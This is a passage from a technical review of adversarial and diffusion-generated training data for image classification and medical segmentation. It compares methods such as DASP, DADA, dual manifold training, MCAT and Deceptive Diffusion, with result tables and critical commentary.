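For a small enough step, the gain formula holds for any smooth loss and any data, including images with random masks. It can therefore fit any result after the fact, because we can say the gradient of the hard images was well aligned if they helped and misaligned if they did harm. The formula would explain the results only if it could predict them from separate measurements of the gradient's length and angle.

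FID is a poor substitute for measuring the angle, because swapping all the masks at random would ruin the training data without changing FID. PaperNotes reports that gains grew with the quality of the diffusion model, as the formula predicts. But on Polyps, the Miner added 3.4 points to DiffBoost, which has the best FID of the three models in the table, and 3.5 points to SegDiff, which has the worst.

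The formula also covers only one training step, or a few. Zhang and colleagues extend it to K steps and show that the main term grows with K, while the bound on the error grows with K². In the example above, set A's gain would be 0.08K if its gradient stayed constant, and the error bound would be 0.005K². The bound would equal the gain after 16 steps, whereas real training takes thousands.

The formula is still useful for understanding why neither realism nor difficulty is enough. One could test it directly by computing the gradient for each set of synthetic images, measuring its angle to the gradient on held-out real images, and predicting which set will help most before training on any of them.

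### How the Miner fails

Zhang and colleagues describe four kinds of failure:

- **Rare anatomy.** The diffusion model saw few examples of unusual shapes, so it invents implausible or blurred tissue.
- **Missing small objects.** A nodule or thin vessel in the mask may not appear in the image. Small objects contribute little to the loss, so the search has little reason to preserve them.
- **Damage to images that were already hard.** If the original noise would have produced a hard image, the Miner may add artefacts to it.
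- **Mismatched masks.** The image and mask sometimes disagree about where a structure is, probably because such a mismatch is an easy way to raise the loss.

Missing objects and mismatched masks both produce wrong labels, and the cap on the loss offers little protection against them. In the earlier example of trees painted over 10% of the sky, the mislabelled pixels added 0.46 to the average loss, still below the cap of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues say that mismatches are infrequent and that plain samples often have similar or worse faults, but they acknowledge the Miner may amplify the diffusion model's weaknesses. They suggest filtering the images or enforcing their structure more strictly.

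*Preserve the Hard, Regenerate the Rest* (2026) finds the regions of a real image that the segmentation model is most uncertain about, keeps those pixels and their labels, and has a diffusion model repaint everything around them. The training loss counts only the original pixels, so mistakes in the repainted area can't introduce wrong labels. The drawback is that the method creates new surroundings but no new hard regions.

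### AVDM and brain vessels

Another remedy for mismatched masks is to train the generator to follow them. *AVDM* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this for three-dimensional MRI scans of blood vessels in the brain, where many branches are so thin that a small shift moves them out of the mask. As in ALDM, a segmentation network serves as the discriminator. AVDM also uses inversion, null-text optimisation and ControlNet to build new scans from existing ones.

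In AVDM, "adversarial" refers to training with a discriminator that judges whether a scan is realistic and matches its vessels. AVDM doesn't look for scans that the final segmentation model gets wrong, so it tests the value of accurate masks rather than hard examples.

Dai and colleagues built the generator using 127 scans from three centres and tested nnU-Net on three other datasets. In the next table, "no examples" means nnU-Net was trained without scans from the test dataset, and "a few" means it was fine-tuned on some. MAISI, another diffusion-based generator, was the strongest competitor. The figures are Dice scores in per cent.

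| Test dataset | MAISI, no examples | AVDM, no examples | MAISI, a few | AVDM, a few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IXI-Guys | 56.33 | 58.15 | 81.93 | 83.86 |
| ICBM | 50.83 | 52.11 | 74.09 | 76.57 |
| LocH | 35.66 | 44.95 | 72.89 | 74.60 |

AVDM mostly led by one to three points, but by nine on LocH without examples. Its FID was also lower on all three source datasets, with 10.63 against MAISI's 13.85 on one. With a few examples, the full method beat the best version missing one component by 0.7 to 1.7 points.

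Dai and colleagues compare AVDM only with other generators. They don't report how nnU-Net performs when trained on the 127 real scans alone, so the study can't show that the synthetic scans add anything to real data. Reviewers also questioned the choice of competitors, and Dai and colleagues replied that they were leaving comparisons with more diffusion models to future work.

### An attack weighted by uncertainty

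Two colonoscopy studies do attack the target model, and both found that it helped. *Uncertainty-aware Diffusion-based Adversarial Attack for Realistic Colonoscopy Image Synthesis* (Jeong, Cho and colleagues, 2024) presents DASP, which first makes new masks and then images to fit them. The masks come from a diffusion model that learns to reverse random pixel flips rather than Gaussian noise. The flips continue until each pixel is equally likely to be black or white. A second diffusion model turns the mask into a colonoscopy image.

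DASP then runs ten steps of Diff-PGD on the image to raise the segmentation model's loss. It gives more weight to pixels whose predicted probability of being polyp is closer to 50%. If s is the model's raw score for "polyp", where zero means a probability of 50%, the weight is proportional to exp(−s²/8). This factor is 1 at a score of 0, 0.61 at a score of 2 (a probability of 88%), and 0.01 at a score of 6 (99.8%). The attack therefore concentrates on the edges of polyps.

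This weighting also protects against wrong labels. If the generator failed to draw part of a polyp, a good model will confidently classify those pixels as background, so the attack gives them little weight. Entropy guidance in Deliberate Practice offers the same protection.

Jeong and colleagues tested DASP on Kvasir-SEG, a set of 1,000 colonoscopy images, using twice as many synthetic training images as real ones. The table gives mIoU for two segmentation networks.

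| Masks | Attack | Uncertainty weights | U-Net | U-Net++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | None | – | 92.22 | 92.10 |
| Generated | None | – | 92.66 | 92.39 |
| Generated | PGD | Yes | 92.88 | 92.79 |
| Generated | Diff-PGD | No | 92.68 | 92.81 |
| Generated | Diff-PGD | Yes | 93.10 | 93.06 |

The full attack added 0.4 points for U-Net and 0.7 for U-Net++. Most of the improvement came from synthetic data without any attack, since U-Net reached only 87.95 with real images and simple flips. In their reply to reviewers, Jeong and colleagues concede that the attack without weights brings only a minor gain. A one-step attack took 6 seconds instead of 68 but scored 92.6, which is no better than training without an attack.

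Even plain PGD noise, the clearest case of an artificial example, did slightly better here than no attack, which conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' claim that such examples are detrimental. But the differences are a few tenths of a point on a test set of about 100 images, so they are weak evidence for or against the claim. DASP also beat ten conventional augmentation methods, but Jeong and colleagues applied those only to real images, whereas DASP also benefited from a generator.

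### Making false positives for polyp detectors

*Targeted False Positive Synthesis via Detector-guided Adversarial Diffusion Attacker* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2025) provides the stronger counterexample. DASP's attack counts only pixels inside the polyp, so it looks for polyps that the model would miss. Zhou and colleagues look for the opposite mistake, where a detector marks harmless tissue as a polyp. Existing systems raise about five such false alarms a minute, which can distract doctors during an examination.

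Their method, DADA, repaints a chosen box in a real colonoscopy image. The correct answer for the box is "no polyp", so the generator must never draw one there. To ensure this, they train the diffusion model on ordinary polyp images but leave out the loss inside the polyps' boxes:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert (1-m)\odot(\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t))\big\rVert^2$$

Here m is 1 inside a polyp's box and 0 elsewhere. The model learns to restore the bowel wall but gets no training in restoring polyps.

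DADA then takes 1,000 denoising steps. At each step, it labels the chosen box as if it contained a polyp and changes the image slightly to move the detector's output toward that label. The rest of the image stays close to the real image. The resulting images include folds, round openings and bright reflections that resemble polyps.

The next table shows why the restricted generator matters. It gives F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of polyps found. YOLO and DETR are detectors, and the hospital dataset has 1,516 images.

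| Generator | Attack | YOLO, Kvasir | YOLO, hospital | DETR, Kvasir | DETR, hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.941 | 0.852 | 0.901 | 0.693 |
| Ordinary | No | 0.937 | 0.850 | 0.897 | 0.689 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 0.931 | 0.840 | 0.891 | 0.684 |
| Background only | No | 0.947 | 0.858 | 0.904 | 0.699 |
| Background only | Yes | 0.969 | 0.891 | 0.927 | 0.720 |

The attack made the detectors worse in all four cases with an ordinary generator, where some boxes labelled "no polyp" contained polyps, but improved them in all four with the background-only generator. ASAM's ablation had the same pattern, but this result is easier to interpret because the cause of the wrong labels is clear.

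Zhou and colleagues also varied the attack's step size. The table shows the results for YOLO, with the FID and the share of images that fooled the model measured on Kvasir.

| Step size | FID | Images that fooled YOLO | F1, Kvasir | F1, hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.62 | 17.7% | 0.959 | 0.868 |
| 0.002 | 5.97 | 68.1% | 0.967 | 0.887 |
| 0.003 | 8.23 | 88.5% | 0.969 | 0.891 |
| 0.004 | 9.64 | 92.4% | 0.963 | 0.861 |
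| 0.005 | 10.75 | 95.1% | 0.954 | 0.859 |

The images that fooled the detector most often were not the best for training. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline at larger steps to noise in the images. Some boxes may also have looked so much like polyps that the label "no polyp" no longer fit, and no endoscopist appears to have checked them. The main results use the best step size from this table, so they may be slightly optimistic.

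Even so, every step size did at least as well as the same generator without an attack. These examples helped even though they count as artificial under Zhang and colleagues' definition, because the attack alters the image during sampling. The attack's strength and the correctness of the labels seem to matter more than whether the sampler was modified. DADA may also help because it changes visible tissue, whereas the guided images in Zhang and colleagues' comparison differed from plain ones only by faint noise.

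Zhou and colleagues told reviewers that the attack raises the time per image from 35 to 247 seconds. They also acknowledge that DADA can't make false positives that resemble the polyps a detector misses. This is because the search is guided by what the detector has learned about how polyps look.

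## Combining generative models with pixel-level attacks

On-manifold training can improve accuracy on new images and PGD training can protect against pixel noise, but neither gives both benefits. The simplest way to combine them is to train on both kinds of example. A generator can also supply more ordinary images for PGD to attack, or become part of the attack.

### Training on both kinds of example

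When on-manifold training fails on photographs, the cause may be the idea or a poor generator. Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, removed this ambiguity by building a dataset, On-Manifold ImageNet (OM-ImageNet), that consists entirely of a generator's outputs:

1. Choose 69,480 training and 7,200 test photographs from ten broad ImageNet classes.
2. Train StyleGAN on the training photographs.
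3. For each photograph, find the style code w whose image g(w) looks most like it, judging by pixel differences and by LPIPS, a neural network's measure of visual similarity.
4. Replace the photograph with g(w) and keep its label.

Lin and colleagues therefore know the manifold exactly, although it is StyleGAN's manifold and not that of real photographs. Their method, dual manifold adversarial training, runs a pixel attack and a latent attack on every training image and adds the two losses:

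$$\min_\theta \sum_i \left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\, g(w_i)+\delta,\, y_i) \;+\; \max_{\lVert\lambda\rVert_\infty\le\eta} L(\theta,\, g(w_i+\lambda),\, y_i)\right]$$

The pixel limit ε is 4/255 and the latent limit η is 0.02. Each attack takes five steps in training and 50 in testing. The next table gives a ResNet-50's accuracy in per cent. The last three columns show attacks that no classifier was trained on: adversarially chosen fog and snow, and pixel noise limited by its Euclidean length instead of at each pixel.

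| Training | Unaltered | PGD | Latent attack | Fog | Snow | Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| PGD examples | 73.3 | 38.9 | 7.2 | 19.8 | 46.4 | 42.0 |
| Latent examples | 78.1 | 0.3 | 27.5 | 22.4 | 28.4 | 5.9 |
| Both | 78.0 | 37.9 | 20.5 | 31.8 | 51.2 | 51.4 |

Dual training kept nearly all the accuracy gain from latent examples and nearly all the PGD resistance from pixel examples, but lost 7 points under the latent attack. It beat either kind of training alone on all three unfamiliar attacks, by 5 to 9 points. Some of that lead may come from having more training examples, since the dual method trains on two attacked versions of each image and the others train on one. A classifier trained on two different PGD versions of each image would have been a useful control.

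The first three rows nearly repeat the ImageNet figures from Xiao and colleagues' comparison of the two kinds of training, so the two papers aren't independent evidence on ImageNet. Only the accuracy under PGD after latent training differs. Xiao and colleagues give it as 0.03%, a figure that Lin and colleagues report for a classifier trained with a one-step latent search.

That one-step search was the best choice for accuracy alone. It reached 80.8% on OM-ImageNet and 79.2% on the original test photographs. On those photographs, dual training reached 74.7% and ordinary training 67.2%. But the ordinary classifier was trained on StyleGAN's reconstructions and tested on real photographs. Lin and colleagues don't report results for a classifier trained on the photographs themselves, so the comparison doesn't show that a defender who has real photographs should replace them with reconstructions.

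### Letting PGD attack generated images

The best results against pixel attacks come from using a generator to make ordinary images, then adding noise to them with PGD as one would with photographs. This involves no search of the latent space. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reported that a million images from a diffusion model raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy under attack by 6.29 percentage points. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues developed the method and studied why it works in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021).

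They train a generator and an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The classifier labels the generated images, and a second, robust classifier then trains on both sets:

$$\min_\theta\;\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\,\text{real}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\,\text{generated}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L(\theta, x+\delta, \hat y(x))\Big]$$

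Here ŷ(x) is the ordinary classifier's label, and α is the share of real images. With α = 0.3, a batch of 1,000 contains 300 real images and 700 generated images.

These training examples end up off the manifold, even if the generated images lie close to it, because PGD then adds its usual unnatural noise. The generator provides more starting points for the attack.

Gowal and colleagues compared five sources of a million extra images. The Gaussian source fits a normal distribution to the pixels of each class, and its samples are little more than coloured blurs. VDVAE is a VAE, and DDPM is the diffusion model of Ho and colleagues. Accuracy is given in per cent and measured under a set of attacks with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

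| Extra images | FID | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.4 |
| Gaussian | 117.6 | 55.4 |
| VDVAE | 26.4 | 55.5 |
| BigGAN | 13.8 | 56.0 |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.6 | 58.2 |
| DDPM | 3.2 | 60.7 |

Even the blurry images helped a little. StyleGAN2 has a slightly better FID than DDPM but helped much less, so FID alone doesn't predict how useful the images are. Gowal and colleagues also used Inception features to find each generated image's nearest neighbour among equal numbers of training, test and other generated images. With an ideal generator, a third of the nearest neighbours would come from each set. The nearest neighbour was another generated image for about 42% of DDPM's images, 45% of StyleGAN2's and 70% of BigGAN's. BigGAN's images therefore either resemble one another too much or lie far from real ones.

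They explain the benefit with a set of sufficient conditions. For a network of unlimited size, the labelling classifier must be right on every realistic image, and the generator must have some chance of producing images near any realistic one. The generator must also never produce an image that is adversarial to the labelling classifier, because that image would get the wrong label. Random samples rarely violate this last condition, but a search for high loss targets images that do. Because the method doesn't search with the generator, it avoids most of the labelling problems of on-manifold search.

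In practice, the conditions only need to hold roughly. Labels from a classifier with just 74.5% accuracy were still good enough to train a robust classifier that scored 59.8% under attack, above the previous record of 57.1% for training without outside data.

### Better diffusion models and more images

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) kept almost the same training recipe but replaced DDPM with EDM, a newer diffusion model. EDM takes the class as an input, so the requested class serves as the label and no classifier is needed to label the images. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, with accuracy in per cent. The attack is AutoAttack with a limit of 8/255, and Gowal and colleagues added one further attack.

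| Work | Generated images | Unaltered | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous record | None | 85.3 | 57.1 |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 100 million | 88.7 | 66.1 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 50 million | 93.3 | 70.7 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 300 million | 93.7 | 73.7 |

Generated data has improved ordinary accuracy and resistance to pixel attacks at the same time, at least compared with earlier adversarial training.

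One reason is that adversarial training on a small dataset causes severe robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images falls while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. Without generated images, Wang and colleagues' smaller network reached 54.4% accuracy under AutoAttack early in training but fell to 45.3% by the end. Adding 500,000 generated images eliminated the drop. In a short run, adding more images hardly helped this network, whose accuracy rose from 62.8% with 500,000 images to 64.5% with 50 million. A larger network that trained for longer benefited from the extra images.

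Better generated images improve robustness up to a point. Training on images that EDM made in five steps, which were poor (FID 35.5), gave 57.8% accuracy under attack. Ten steps cut the FID to 2.5 and raised accuracy to 62.8%. Twenty steps cut the FID to 1.8 but raised accuracy by only another half a percentage point.

Wang and colleagues could also trade one kind of accuracy for the other. They used TRADES, a loss that separates the two goals:

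$$L(f(x),\,y) \;+\; \beta\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L\big(f(x),\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images, and the second penalises any change in the classifier's output under attack. Raising β from 2 to 5 lowered ordinary accuracy from 92.5% to 91.1% and raised accuracy under attack from 62.3% to 63.4%. Beyond 5, ordinary accuracy kept falling and robustness stopped improving.

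The gains are less impressive on more varied photographs. On TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet with small images, a million images from an EDM trained only on TinyImageNet raised accuracy under attack from 21.6% to 23.4%. Training EDM on all of ImageNet instead raised it to 31.3%. Most of that improvement therefore came from photographs outside the classifier's training set, which influenced the classifier through the generator. On full ImageNet with a limit of 4/255, Gowal and colleagues gained only 0.9 points, from 44.4% to 45.3%.

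### How far scale can go

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks robust classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Salvatore and colleagues point out that this score is an upper limit on true robustness, since someone may find a stronger attack. The 73.7% in the table was a record when Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues published it in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). The 2026 classifier by Huang, Chen and Lin scores 1.7 points lower under AutoAttack but about 1.5 points higher on unaltered images.

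Bartoldson and colleagues got there by working out how to divide a computing budget. They trained networks of eight sizes on generated datasets of different sizes and qualities, then fitted the loss with a formula borrowed from research on language models:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. In the full version, B and E also depend on the generator's FID. With good generated images, the fit implies that N and D should grow at about the same rate, so a budget 100 times larger should go toward a network about ten times larger and about ten times more data.

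By this standard, Wang and colleagues' network, with 267 million parameters, was too big for its dataset. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same amount of computation, reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. The record-setting run used an even larger network and 500 million training samples, one in eight of which was a real photograph.

The same formula predicts that robustness levels off near 90%, even with perfect generated data. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 fast graphics cards of the time. This is a long extrapolation, since the record network used somewhat over 10²¹ operations. But a ceiling is plausible, because Bartoldson and colleagues found that some attacked images no longer match their labels.

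Bartoldson and colleagues asked three members of their own team to classify the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled their best network. On average, the three got about 64% right. If people also got the other 7,371 images right, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. The researchers judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid. Some showed nothing recognisable, and in 39% of the invalid images, most of the three people made the same mistake as the network. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

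This weakens the usual assumption that limiting perturbations to 8/255 keeps the label correct. It works well for ordinary classifiers, which fail on noise that means nothing to people. Such noise doesn't affect a very robust classifier, so an attack succeeds mostly by adding faint features of another class, and in a 32 by 32 pixel picture these can turn a horse into something else. Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that attacks during training also produce such images. If so, as pixel defences improve, they will gradually run into the same problem of wrong labels as on-manifold search.

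### A generator inside the attack

Adversarial training gives the least protection to classes with very few images. In *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, Xian, Yang and Yu (2026) attribute this to frequent classes crowding rare ones in the classifier's feature space, and to attacks on rare classes drifting into regions that contain no real data. Their method, MCAT, has a remedy for each problem.

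Against drift, they train a small generator G_y for each class y. It produces feature vectors, the 512 numbers that the classifier computes just before its final layer, which are much simpler than images. The attack is PGD with a penalty:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\; L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - \lambda\, d_y(\phi(x+\delta)), \qquad d_y(u)=\min_z \lVert u-G_y(z)\rVert^2$$

φ gives the features of the attacked image, and d_y measures how far they are from anything the generator can produce. With λ = 0.1, a perturbation with a loss of 3 and a distance of 20 scores 3 − 2 = 1. Another with a loss of 2 and a distance of 4 scores 1.6, so the attack prefers it. The attacked image still carries pixel noise of up to 8/255, so MCAT keeps the features near those of natural images but not the image itself.

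To counter crowding, a second term in the training loss pushes the final layer's class vectors towards equal lengths and equal angles between them, like three arrows in a plane spaced 120 degrees apart.

Xian and colleagues tested MCAT on a version of CIFAR-100 in which the most common class has 100 times as many training images as the rarest. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with AutoAttack at 8/255.

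| Training | Unaltered | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 56.1 | 25.9 | 12.1 |
| With the drift penalty | 56.3 | 27.6 | 15.8 |
| With even class vectors | 56.5 | 28.6 | 14.9 |
| MCAT | 62.3 | 34.6 | 20.0 |

The best competing method reached 31.5% overall and 16.1% on rare classes. As expected, the drift penalty helped rare classes most. On unaltered images, the two parts added only 0.2 and 0.4 points separately but 6.2 together. Xian and colleagues call the parts complementary, but that hardly explains a gain ten times the sum of the separate gains. They list the modified attack only under the full method, so the versions with one part may lack that attack as well as the other part.

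The paper also gives MCAT's AutoAttack accuracy in this setting as 34.6%, 31.5% and 37.5% in different places, a spread twice its lead over the best competitor. The proof that MCAT controls the risk from pixel attacks adds the distance penalty to the loss, but training subtracts it, so the proof doesn't cover the method that Xian and colleagues ran.

The generator's training loss, as written, is also flawed because it compares G_y(z) for a random z with the features of an unrelated random image. Suppose the features of a class are −1 for half its images and +1 for the rest. An output of g then has an average squared error of g² + 1, which is smallest at g = 0 for every z. The generator that minimizes this loss would therefore ignore z and always return the class average, so the "manifold" would be a single point. The outputs of the real generators do seem to depend on z, because searching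 over z improved the results. Still, part of the benefit may come from keeping attacked features near the class average.

### Training a diffusion model on attacked images

In the methods so far, the generator learns from natural images. In *Deceptive Diffusion*, Beerens, Higham and Higham (2024) instead train a diffusion model to produce adversarial images directly. They ran PGD on all 60,000 MNIST training digits, limiting the Euclidean length of each change to 2, and fooled a classifier with 51,918 of them. They then trained the diffusion model on those attacked digits with their original labels.

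When given a request for a "3", the diffusion model now usually generates a new image of a 3 that the classifier misreads. The classifier got 93.6% of 1,000 generated digits wrong, whereas it read 99.5% of the digits from a diffusion model trained on clean data as the requested digit. Its mistakes followed the same pattern as those caused by PGD, although the diffusion model was not given the wrong labels that the attack had produced.

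Once trained, the model needs no gradients from the classifier and no search for each image, so it takes much less compute to run than adversarial guidance. AdvSPADE also built the attack into the generator, but through the training loss, whereas Beerens and colleagues change only the training data. Their digits probably lie off the manifold of natural handwriting, because the diffusion model has learned to reproduce PGD's perturbations along with the strokes.

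Gowal and colleagues' method would fail on such images because its labelling classifier could mislabel a deceptive 3 as a 5. Using the requested class as the label avoids this only if the image shows that class. Beerens and colleagues did not have people check whether it does.

They suggest using the images for adversarial training but don't try it. This would be difficult in practice because the diffusion model learns the weaknesses of one fixed classifier. A classifier changes during training, so they would have to repeatedly attack the whole dataset and retrain the diffusion model.

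The experiment also reveals a risk of using generated training data. When Beerens and colleagues replaced part of the clean training set with attacked digits, the share of the generator's outputs that were misread rose roughly in proportion. An attacker who secretly alters a fifth of a generator's training images could therefore make about a fifth of its output misleading.

### Protection, cost and ordinary accuracy

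The methods protect against different attacks and have different costs.

| Method | Protection shown | Main computing cost | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual manifold training | Pixel, latent and some unfamiliar attacks | Two attacks per image, one of them through StyleGAN | 3 points above ordinary training, on reconstructed images |
| PGD on generated images | Pixel attacks | Up to hundreds of millions of generated images, and long training | Well above earlier PGD training |
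| MCAT | Pixel attacks, especially on rare classes | About 18% more training time for the latent search | 6 points above TRADES |
| Deceptive Diffusion | None tested | Attacking a dataset and training a diffusion model | Not tested |

The strongest evidence is for PGD on generated images, which several groups have evaluated using the same public test. However, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one, not counting the extra compute for larger datasets. The images only need to be generated once, and others can reuse them.

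Even this method has not removed the accuracy penalty. *VanillaBench* (2026) finds that robust CIFAR-10 classifiers are 4.8 to 7.8 points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary classifiers of the same architecture, though the gap looks smaller for newer robust classifiers. The robust classifiers it covers score at most 64% under AutoAttack. Wang and colleagues' best WideResNet-28-10, a common network size, classifies 92.4% of unaltered images correctly. The ordinary WideResNet-28-10 in Salvatore and colleagues' study reaches 94.8% without any generated data.

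Adding a latent search is worthwhile when an attacker can change lighting, weather or pose as well as pixels, but there is little reason to add one if only pixel noise is expected. Lin and colleagues' dual method predates the large generated datasets and used fewer than 70,000 images. Running both attacks on millions of diffusion images would be an obvious next experiment, but the latent search would then have to go through a diffusion sampler, which is far slower than StyleGAN.
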